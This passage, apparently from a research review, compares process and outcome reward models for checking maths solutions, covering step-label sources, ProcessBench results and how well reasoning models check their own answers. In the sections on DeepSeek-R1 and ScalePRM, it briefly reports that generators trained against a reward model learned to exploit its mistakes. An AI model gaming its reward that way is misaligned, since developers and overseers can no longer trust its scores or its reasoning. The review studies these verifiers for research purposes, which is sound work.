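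They varied how they trained both the generator and the verifier. One generator learned from its own sampled solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which counts as process supervision because every step serves as an example. The table gives errors in percent, and in every row the system chose among 96 samples.

| Generator learned from | Selection method | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
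|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority voting | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

With majority voting, the two generators got almost the same share of final answers wrong, but the one trained on final answers made more reasoning errors. In school arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong number, so feedback on the final answer discourages most bad steps, but not those that still lead to the right answer. The face-mask solution came from the generator trained on final answers, and that kind of training reinforces it because its final answer is correct.

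The choice of verifier mattered much less. When the PRM and the ORM chose among the same generator's solutions, they were within a point of each other on both measures. The annotators disagreed by more than that, since the PRM's reasoning error is 0.5% if both annotators must call a step wrong and 6.5% if one is enough. Both verifiers beat majority voting by seven or eight points on final answers, but this experiment gives no good reason to prefer step labels to outcome labels when training a verifier.

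The ORM seems to have learned to check steps, even though its training label for every step was whether the final answer was right. Its predictions for each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in areas outside maths where bad reasoning more often leads to a good result.

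The PRM was also trained on annotators' step labels for only 1,560 solutions, starting from the ORM's weights. The experiment therefore measured how much a small number of step labels adds to an ORM.

The PRM's scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### PRM800K and competition maths

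Lightman and colleagues tested step labels on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels for about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first error. Beyond whether a solution is correct, these labels add information only for wrong solutions, where they show which step went wrong first.

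Human labels are expensive, and a verifier learns little from an obviously wrong solution. The researchers therefore used active learning, which means choosing examples to label based on what the current model gets wrong. They mostly gave labellers solutions that the latest PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have missed an error in each one. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this approach made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

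Lightman and colleagues' main test used 500 MATH problems kept out of training, with 1,860 solutions to each. The PRM selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM's lead over both widened as the number of solutions grew.

The two verifiers had different training data, though. Active learning had filled PRM800K with wrong solutions, which would have made it a poor training set for an ORM, so the ORM was trained on a larger and more ordinary sample. To compare the two kinds of label fairly, the researchers trained smaller models on identical solutions and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels still produced better verifiers than final-answer labels. They also did better than whole-solution labels from the large PRM, which could mark a solution wrong even when its final answer was right. This suggests that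 a verifier benefits from being shown where the error is, and not only from the removal of solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the verifiers on more than 200 questions from recent American exams: Advanced Placement (AP) calculus, chemistry and physics, and the AMC maths competitions. With 100 solutions to each question, the PRM reached 72.9% overall, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM beat majority voting overall but did worse on all three AP exams. In calculus it scored 68.9%, against 80.0% for voting and 86.7% for the PRM. The PRM came first on every exam, though each supplied only a few dozen questions.

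Neither Uesato's team nor Lightman's compared its reward models with self-checking. Lightman's team could easily have defined that baseline by prompting the generator to score the same 1,860 solutions.

### Labels from rollouts

The cost of human labels led other groups to automate the work. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels a step by testing whether a second model, the completer, can still reach the right answer from there. The completer takes the solution up to that step and finishes it eight times, and a program compares the final answers of these continuations, called rollouts, with the reference answer. Hard labelling marks the step correct if at least one rollout gets the right answer, while soft labelling uses the share of rollouts that do. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

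This method produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Wang and colleagues trained their PRMs on hard labels and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows percent accuracy when the system chose among 256 solutions.

| Generator and benchmark | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Vote weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
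| LLemma-34B, GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B, MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B, MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The process reward model (PRM) beat both majority voting and the outcome reward model (ORM) every time, though sometimes narrowly. With DeepSeek-67B, it led majority voting by eight of the 500 MATH problems. When both reward models were used to weight votes, the PRM led the ORM on MATH by 1.1 to 3.2 points.

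The PRM's lead over the ORM was larger on MATH than on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because GSM8K solutions have fewer steps, so one score for the whole solution works well enough. That would help explain why Uesato's PRM and ORM nearly tied on GSM8K while Lightman's were almost six points apart on MATH, although Lightman's team also had about 80 times as many step labels.

A PRM trained on rollout labels also outperformed one trained on the human-labeled PRM800K when both chose among solutions by LLaMA2-70B. This doesn't show that rollout labels are more accurate than human ones, because the rollout data set was about four times as large and its solutions came from models similar to LLaMA2-70B, while PRM800K's came from GPT-4. A PRM may work better on the kind of solution it was trained on.

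Wang and colleagues checked the labels by annotating 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels agreed with their annotations 86% of the time when LLaMA2-70B made four rollouts per step. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for the training labels, which came from eight rollouts by the much smaller LLemma-7B and many of which were for harder problems. More rollouts also made hard labels less accurate, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer by luck after a wrong step.

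The verifier's strength relative to the generator also mattered. A 70-billion-parameter PRM greatly improved selection among solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator, but with the sizes reversed, PRM selection did worse than majority voting. The team saw a similar effect after training Mistral-7B with a PRM's scores as the reward. Before this training, the PRM selected correct answers to 37.3% of MATH problems and majority voting to 35.1%. Afterwards, the PRM reached 41.1% and voting 42.3%, so the generator had become too strong for the PRM to improve on voting.

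*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to reduce the computation rollouts need by organising them as a tree search. The method produced over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators. With the resulting verifier, Gemini Pro's success rate on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. But the system used the verifier's scores to weight a vote, so voting alone would have produced part of that gain.

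### Noise in the labels

A rollout label records whether a particular completer can still reach the right answer after a step, so it can be wrong about the step itself. For example, almost any completer would still reach the correct answer, 12, after the false statement that there are two days in a day, so that step would be labeled correct. The opposite error is more likely on hard problems, where every rollout may fail after a correct step.

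Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. (They are from Alibaba's Qwen team, not the group behind *Generative Verifiers*.) They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each step. They trained a PRM on each set of labels, and a third on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. Each PRM then chose among eight answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem in seven benchmarks.

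On average, majority voting got 66.2% of the questions right, and all three PRMs did slightly worse. The PRM trained on rollout labels reached 65.9%, the one trained on the judge's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. The eight answers included a correct one for 74.7% of the questions, so a better verifier could have improved on the vote.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, but the conditions were different. Majority voting with the Qwen generator already got 87.1% on MATH, about twice what it got with the 2023 models. The PRMs also had only eight answers to choose from, and in the earlier experiments the PRMs' lead grew with the number of solutions.

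The three PRMs ranked in the opposite order on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 on average, the one trained on the judge's labels 46.5, and the one trained on rollout labels 40.1. On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on human labels accepted 87.3%. This would be expected if rollouts often fail after good steps on hard problems. The comparison between rollout and judge labels is cleaner because both used the same solutions.

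As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error, which discarded about 60% of the data. The PRM trained on the remaining data did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. With the filtered data, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. In a separate test on unfiltered rollout labels, hard labels worked best with the most lenient threshold, under which a step counts as wrong only if all eight rollouts fail.

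The team used this filter to train two final PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 67.6% in the same best-of-8 test, 1.4 points above majority voting, which it beat on all seven benchmarks. It began as a copy of the generator whose answers it was checking, so the gain didn't require a different or larger starting model. The 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 69.3%, but an ORM of the same size averaged 68.9% and beat it on four of the seven benchmarks, so scoring the steps had little advantage over scoring the whole solution for choosing final answers.

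Training had a much larger effect on finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5 on ProcessBench when only prompted to judge the steps, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM trained from it scored 78.3. This shows how much a model can improve as a checker without a change of family or size, but it doesn't test self-checking, because the solutions came from various models.

### Best-of-N as a test of step checking

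A verifier can apparently be the best of three at choosing answers and the worst at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to best-of-N itself. They read a sample of the Qwen generator's correct answers and found that many relied on flawed steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM that detects the flawed steps gives those solutions low scores. If it then prefers a careful solution that ends in a wrong answer, its best-of-N accuracy falls, while a PRM that misses the flawed steps is credited with a right answer.

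Most PRMs available at the time overlooked wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues collected such solutions, and no open PRM from another group found the wrong step in more than 28% of them on average. Their own final PRMs found it in 53.9% and 58.1%.

Some PRMs also seemed to rely heavily on the last step, which usually states the final answer. In four of the open PRMs, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score has the most influence on both the product and the minimum, so these PRMs worked much like ORMs. The researchers think this happened because developers tuned their PRMs to do well in best-of-N.

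Best-of-N accuracy is a reasonable way to judge a PRM for someone who needs only the right number, however the PRM arrives at its scores. But it is a poor guide if the PRM has to show a student where a solution went wrong, or check a proof that has no final number.

The rule for combining step scores also affects the comparison. A PRM trained on human labels estimates whether each step is correct, so multiplying its scores makes sense. A PRM trained on rollouts estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Its last score already reflects the whole solution, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked much better for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked better for the others. The 65.9% average for rollout labels used the product, so it probably understates how well that PRM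 could choose answers.

### Labels from the model's own judgement

*R-PRM* (2025) likewise describes rollouts as resource-intensive, biased and noisy, and calls the shortage of good step-level data an unsolved problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work that trains step verifiers using formal verification tools, which check reasoning by fixed logical rules, instead of human annotators.

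Formal tools suit subjects in which logic determines whether a step is right, and *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that PRM research has mostly stayed with such subjects. Its own PRM judges answers that draw on retrieved documents, where each step must be logically sound and supported by the text. *BioPRM* (2026) applies PRMs to laboratory protocols in biology. A protocol has no final number to compare with a reference, so Math-Shepherd-style rollouts would be hard to use.

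Labels would be easier to get from the generator's own ratings of each step, which need neither annotators nor reference answers. *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared this source with rollouts. Its verifier, Tree-PLV, learns from pairs of steps instead of labels for single steps. At each point in a solution, the generator proposes several possible next steps, and the system runs eight rollouts from each to measure how often it leads to the right answer. The system then extends the most successful step and repeats the process, building a tree of partial solutions.

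Two alternative steps form a training pair if their success rates differ by at least 0.375, or three rollouts out of eight. The verifier then learns to give the better path a higher score than the worse one, by reducing

loss = −log σ(score of better path − score of worse path)

at each step after the paths divide. Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, which is all that best-of-N needs. It also makes the training less sensitive to noise, since a rollout estimate can be too high or too low without changing which of the two steps is better.

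With Mistral-7B as the generator and 64 solutions per problem, Tree-PLV reached 82.8% accuracy on GSM8K, against 67.6% for majority voting, 70.7% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 74.9% for a verifier trained by the Math-Shepherd method. On MATH it reached 26.8%, against 17.0% for majority voting. Its lead over majority voting almost vanished on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, where it scored 83.3% and majority voting 82.9%. The ORM and the Math-Shepherd verifier scored lower, at 67.1% and 79.2%. The gains were also smaller with better generators. With WizardMath-7B, a model specialised in maths, Tree-PLV led majority voting by only 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH.

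He and colleagues built another set of trees to test the generator's evaluations of its own steps as a source of labels. In these trees, the evaluations helped determine the rewards. A verifier trained on pairs from these trees with the same settings chose correct answers less often than Tree-PLV for every generator they tried, on both GSM8K and MATH. They describe the gap as significant but report it only in plots.

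This is one of the few direct comparisons between a model's judgement of its own steps and another source of feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that judgement. The self-evaluation trees came from Monte Carlo tree search instead of a search that always extends the best step, so the two verifiers may have learned from different kinds of solution. Rollout rewards also depend on the reference answers, which a model judging its own steps doesn't have. The experiment supports the view that a model's judgement of its own steps is a poor training signal for a verifier. But both verifiers were separate trained models, so the experiment didn't test whether that judgement would do worse than a verifier if the model used it directly to choose an answer.

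He and colleagues came closer to such a test by scoring the same solutions with Tree-PLV and with the generator's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own text. Tree-PLV scored correct solutions 35% higher than wrong ones. The generator's confidence was only 2% higher for correct solutions, and the two groups' scores largely overlapped. But this confidence reflects how predictable the wording is as well as whether the reasoning holds. Unlike Zhao's team with Gemini, He's team did not ask the generator to reread its solutions and judge them.

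## Do process reward models still help when the generator is a reasoning model?

Most of the generators in those experiments wrote short solutions that went straight from the question to the answer. A reasoning model tries an approach, rereads its work, and starts again if something looks wrong, often over thousands of words. By the time it finishes an answer, it has already done some of the checking that a PRM used to add.

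### How rechecking emerges from final-answer rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that picked up this habit without any labels on its steps. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each training question. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for using the required format. Training then made an answer more likely if it had scored better than the others in its group, as measured by

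advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every part of a right answer gets the same credit, including any mistake the model later corrected. Rechecking therefore becomes more common if answers that contain it are right more often.

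During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent as the model rechecked its work. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites later analyses suggesting that most of this rechecking has little effect on the final answer.

Rechecking also undermines rollout labelling, the cheapest source of step labels. This method relies on the model that completes the solution failing after a wrong step, but a reasoning model can often recover and still reach the right answer. Preliminary experiments for *Athena* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, to complete the solutions, and more than 98% of the steps were labelled correct. A PRM can learn very little from such labels.

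### Why DeepSeek didn't use a PRM

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gives three reasons for dropping them. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a generator trained against a PRM learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process.

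The last reason applies only to using a PRM as a training reward. In the same passage, *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, and DeepSeek says its failure doesn't show that the approach can't work. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives no figures for the PRM trials, so it is weak evidence on whether a PRM can help choose among a reasoning model's answers.

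A verifier may have little to add when the generator is a reasoning model. On AIME 2024, R1 got 79.8% of the problems right with a single answer and 86.7% with majority voting. At least one of 64 answers was right for 90.0% of the problems. The exam has 30 problems, so a perfect verifier choosing among those answers would have got only one more problem right than majority voting did.

### Reasoning models as step checkers

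*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models find the first wrong step in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems that range from GSM8K to olympiad level. In one problem, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°, but its third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads towards 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. A verifier gets credit only if it identifies the third step as the first error. If a solution has no errors, the verifier has to say so.

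Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in maths located the errors. Three marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same result. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, mostly because the annotators couldn't agree, so the remaining ones are probably easier to judge than typical solutions.

ProcessBench scores a verifier by

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

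where E is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error, and C is the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. The result stays close to the lower of the two. A verifier that accepts every sound solution but finds only 15.5% of the errors scores 26.8, although the plain average would be about 58.

On this test, *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained PRMs with general models that were only prompted to check the steps. The table gives percentages for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, and the average F1 over all four.

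| Model | Use | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | 71.1 | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 71.7 | 80.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained PRM | 64.8 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained PRM | 55.2 | 83.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
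| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Prompted | 24.1 | 92.5 | 49.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Trained PRM | 14.2 | 73.0 | 31.5 |

Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was trained on step labels, yet both beat every trained PRM in the comparison. QwQ-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the best PRM, so size doesn't explain the result. But the reasoning models could reason at length before giving a verdict, whereas these PRMs only output a score for each step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better judgement from that of more computation.

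Twelve Qwen and LLaMA models wrote the solutions in ProcessBench, so DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were finding errors in the work of other, mostly weaker models.

Feng and colleagues found more direct evidence that training on final answers improves step checking. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model this way, its ProcessBench score rose together with its accuracy at solving problems. On GSM8K and MATH, the score rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, before most of the gain in accuracy. Perhaps some of that early rise came from the base model learning to follow the task's instructions.

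The researchers also compared each model's verdicts on problems it could and couldn't solve. From their counts, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it couldn't. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B are 73% and 31%. Feng and colleagues take this link as a sign that solving and checking develop together, but a hard problem is harder both to solve and to check, which would produce a link anyway. More interestingly, DeepSeek-R1 still judged most solutions correctly on problems it couldn't solve.

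Giving a model its own solution for reference helped only the models that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 45.1 to 58.8 (the paper prints 63.9, but the four scores average 58.8). DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B got slightly worse. They may already solve the problem while checking, so seeing their own solution would add nothing and could mislead them.

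The strongest argument for continuing to check steps is that solutions with the right answer can still contain wrong steps. In the data from Zheng's team, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Training on final answers alone would reward all of these solutions. The rates come from non-reasoning models of 2024 and may differ for reasoning models.

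### Choosing among a reasoning model's answers

Feng's team also tested whether a PRM could pick out correct answers by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Each model wrote up to 64 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2024 Chinese national olympiad (CNMO). An external PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, ranked each answer by its lowest-scoring step. The team compared this with a form of self-checking called Self-PRM, in which the generator judged and ranked its own answers.

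Each cell with four numbers gives percent accuracy with 8, 16, 32 and 64 answers.

| Generator and exam | One answer | Pass@K | Majority voting | External PRM | Self-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 90.0, 90.0, 93.3, 93.3 | 80.0, 83.3, 86.7, 86.7 | 83.3, 83.3, 86.7, 86.7 | 83.3, 86.7, 90.0, 90.0 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 73.3, 80.0, 86.7, 93.3 | 76.7, 76.7, 76.7, 76.7 | 73.3, 73.3, 76.7, 76.7 | 76.7, 80.0, 80.0, 80.0 |
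| QwQ-32B, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 | 88.9, 94.4, 94.4, 94.4 | 83.3, 83.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 76.7, 83.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 83.3, 88.9, 88.9, 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 93.3, 93.3, 93.3, 93.3 | 80.0, 83.3, 86.7, 86.7 | 83.3, 83.3, 86.7, 86.7 | 83.3, 86.7, 86.7, 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 86.7, 90.0, 90.0, 93.3 | 76.7, 76.7, 76.7, 76.7 | 76.7, 76.7, 76.7, 76.7 | 76.7, 76.7, 83.3, 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 | 88.9, 88.9, 88.9, 88.9 | 77.8, 83.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 77.8, 77.8, 77.8, 83.3 | 77.8, 83.3, 83.3, 83.3 |

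One problem is worth 3.3 points on an AIME exam and 5.6 points on the CNMO, which has 18 problems, judging by its scores. Two of the QwQ-32B results for eight answers look like mistakes. On AIME 2025, majority voting scores higher than Pass@8, which is impossible on the same answers, and the 76.7% on the CNMO doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems.

Apart from that doubtful CNMO result, the external PRM was always within one problem of majority voting. Self-PRM was never behind majority voting, but its largest lead was two problems. With 64 answers, the external PRM and majority voting tied on every exam. For each generator, both solved 64 of the 78 problems across the three exams, while Self-PRM solved 66. QwQ-32B had produced a correct answer to 73 problems and DeepSeek-R1 to 72, so self-checking closed only a small part of the generation-verification gap. This fits Lu and colleagues'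 finding that reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers.

When the generators checked their own answers to the hardest problems, most of the answers they accepted were wrong. QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 answers to one CNMO problem, but only two of those 55 were correct, a precision of 3.6%. Feng and colleagues put Self-PRM's precision on difficult problems at under 10%. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the same CNMO problem, where ten of the 39 answers it accepted were correct (25.6%). Feng and colleagues suggest that stronger solvers judge their own work more reliably.

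But precision also depends on how many answers were correct to begin with. DeepSeek-R1 solved that problem in 19 of its 64 attempts (30%), so choosing answers at random would have given higher precision than its self-check did. Adding up the paper's results for all the difficult problems it lists gives a fairer comparison.

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult problems listed | 12 | 14 |
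| Answers that were correct | 18 of 768 | 107 of 896 |
| Correct answers accepted (TPR) | 33% | 35% |
| Wrong answers rejected (TNR) | 78% | 79% |
| Precision | 3.4% | 18.3% |

By this count, the two models were about equally good at judging their own answers to hard problems. DeepSeek-R1's precision was higher because more of its answers were correct. Both models rejected nearly four in five wrong answers, but they also rejected two-thirds of the correct ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.5 for QwQ-32B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B's true positive rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 18 correct answers.

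### What a weaker PRM can and can't show

Feng's reranking test shows that one of the best open PRMs of early 2025 was no better than majority voting for these two generators. But this PRM was much weaker than the models it was checking, so scoring steps might still help a reasoning model. The PRM was built from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which solves 23.3% of AIME 2024 according to figures collected in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 solves about 80%. The Math-Shepherd experiments had already shown that a small PRM could do worse than majority voting when it checked a much larger generator.

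The same mismatch makes it hard to attribute Self-PRM's small lead to self-checking, because QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are both better at finding errors than the external PRM, regardless of which model wrote the solution. Feng and colleagues don't report a test in which each of the two judges the other's answers. That would have been more informative, because their ProcessBench scores are almost identical and any difference between judging themselves and judging each other would have been easier to interpret.

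### PRMs that reason before they judge

If PRMs fall short because they are weaker than the generators they check, one remedy is to build the PRM from a reasoning model. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) does this with ThinkPRM, a verifier that writes a long chain of reasoning about a solution before it judges the steps. The researchers started from QwQ-32B-Preview and three smaller Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and fine-tuned them on only 1,000 synthetic examples with 8,000 step labels in total.

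On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than conventional PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels. It also gained more from extra thinking time than an ordinary prompted judge, though long checks use more compute per verdict. Its small training set fits Feng's results, since a reasoning model that can already find errors may need only a few examples to become a usable PRM. But ThinkPRM and the conventional PRMs differ in their starting models as well as in how they judge, so the 8-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

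According to Feng and colleagues, GenPRM, another 2025 system, estimates the relative progress each step makes and uses code to help verify the steps.

ScalePRM addresses the shortage of labels by having a model check each solution repeatedly, which replaces human annotators and reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. Rahman's team then kept one written check per solution that agreed with the majority on every step, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 of these checks.

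The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for a PRM trained on labels from single checks and 66.4 for one trained on labels from a checker that was given the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues think that having the answer led the checker to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in those that didn't. They also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the synthetic labels. Their labels matched the majority labels on 89% of steps and the single-check labels on 76%.

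A smaller version of the experiment comes close to self-checking. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct replaced Qwen3-32B as the checker, so the same model wrote the solutions, judged them and was then trained on its own judgements. The resulting PRM scored 65.1 with majority labels and 61.8 with single checks. In Feng's tests, the same Qwen model scored 52.2 when it was only prompted. The prompts may have differed between the two papers, but the gap suggests that a model's own judgements can be a useful source of step labels if it makes enough of them. Self-evaluation was a worse source than rollouts in earlier work by He and colleagues, but rollouts need reference answers, unlike ScalePRM's labels.

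ScalePRM gives only mixed support to the idea that a PRM should write an explanation before judging. The version that writes only a verdict for each step scored 67.5, while a version that also explains each verdict scored 65.7. Both scored below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (73.5) and far below a prompted DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B.

The version with explanations was the better training reward, however. Rahman's team used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which then averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.1% using the PRM without explanations and 43.9% using rewards for correct final answers. On each of the two AIME exams, the best version beat final-answer rewards by only one problem. This is some evidence against DeepSeek's pessimism about PRMs as rewards, but the generator was a small model that didn't start out as a reasoning model. The team also had to counter ways the model exploited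 the PRM.

Labels on individual steps remain valuable for locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests a new way of training PRMs that beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on MATH. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, was the best overall in that paper's ProcessBench comparison. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly.

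### Training the generator to check its own work

A developer can also train the generator to check its own answers better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares two kinds of training on the same maths problems. One rewards the model for solving a problem. The other has the model solve the problem, then rewards it only for judging correctly whether its answer is right. The training data for judging contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the model can't do well by approving everything.

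The researchers then had the models judge whole solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that checking improved along with solving, but their model had 7 billion parameters, and at that size training to solve helped here too, almost as much as training to judge. The two papers also measure different skills, finding the first wrong step in one and judging the whole answer in the other. Together they suggest that better checking can come with better solving,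 but not that it always will.

Training the model to judge answers made its self-checks useful for choosing among them, but the gain over majority voting alone was only about one point. The researchers sampled 32 answers from each version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and combined the majority vote with the model's own verdicts. For the version trained to judge, adding the verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH and from 25.8% to 27.2% on olympiad problems. For the version trained to solve, adding them lowered accuracy on MATH from 54.2% to 53.0%.

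Learning to judge also made the models better at solving. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge averaged 38.4% on six maths benchmarks, close to the 38.9% for the version trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating the two kinds of training gave 40.3%. To test whether the judge-trained model had become better at catching its mistakes as it worked, the researchers gave it partial solutions containing planted errors, and it recovered from them more often than the other versions did. All of these were small models working on maths, and the paper leaves open whether the benefits extend to larger models or other subjects.

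Both kinds of training depend on reference answers. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, instead gets its training signal from a separate verifier. Such a verifier matters even if the generator later checks its work alone, because the generator learned from the verifier's judgements.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also damage a model's ability to check itself. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained separate copies further on maths, coding, science, following instructions or using tools, and another copy on all five. Each model then judged its own answers, seeing either the final answer alone or the full reasoning as well. The paper calls the second method "process-based", but the model still judges the whole answer and doesn't have to find the wrong step.

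When the reasoning was visible, the average judging score fell from 83.3 before reinforcement learning to 58.1 after training on all five areas. Training on maths alone lowered the average less, to 77.0. After maths training, the model's score for judging its own maths answers rose slightly, from 91.8 to 93.8, but its score on science questions fell from 73.4 to 56.2. Training on tool use raised the average to 91.1. The researchers suggest that working with tools over several turns teaches a model to monitor its own progress, because it has to assess the result of each action before choosing the next.

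The model trained on all five areas did worst at judging how well it had followed instructions, scoring 27.5. It followed the instructions correctly 93.5% of the time, so if the judging score is the share of verdicts that are right, approving every answer would have scored about 93.5. To score 27.5, the model must have rejected at least 70% of its correct answers or failed to give a usable verdict on them. The researchers explain poor scores on this task by saying that a model reads its own plan to write, say, three bullet points, and approves the answer without noticing that it has a different number. That may be true of some of the models, but it can't be the main problem with this one.

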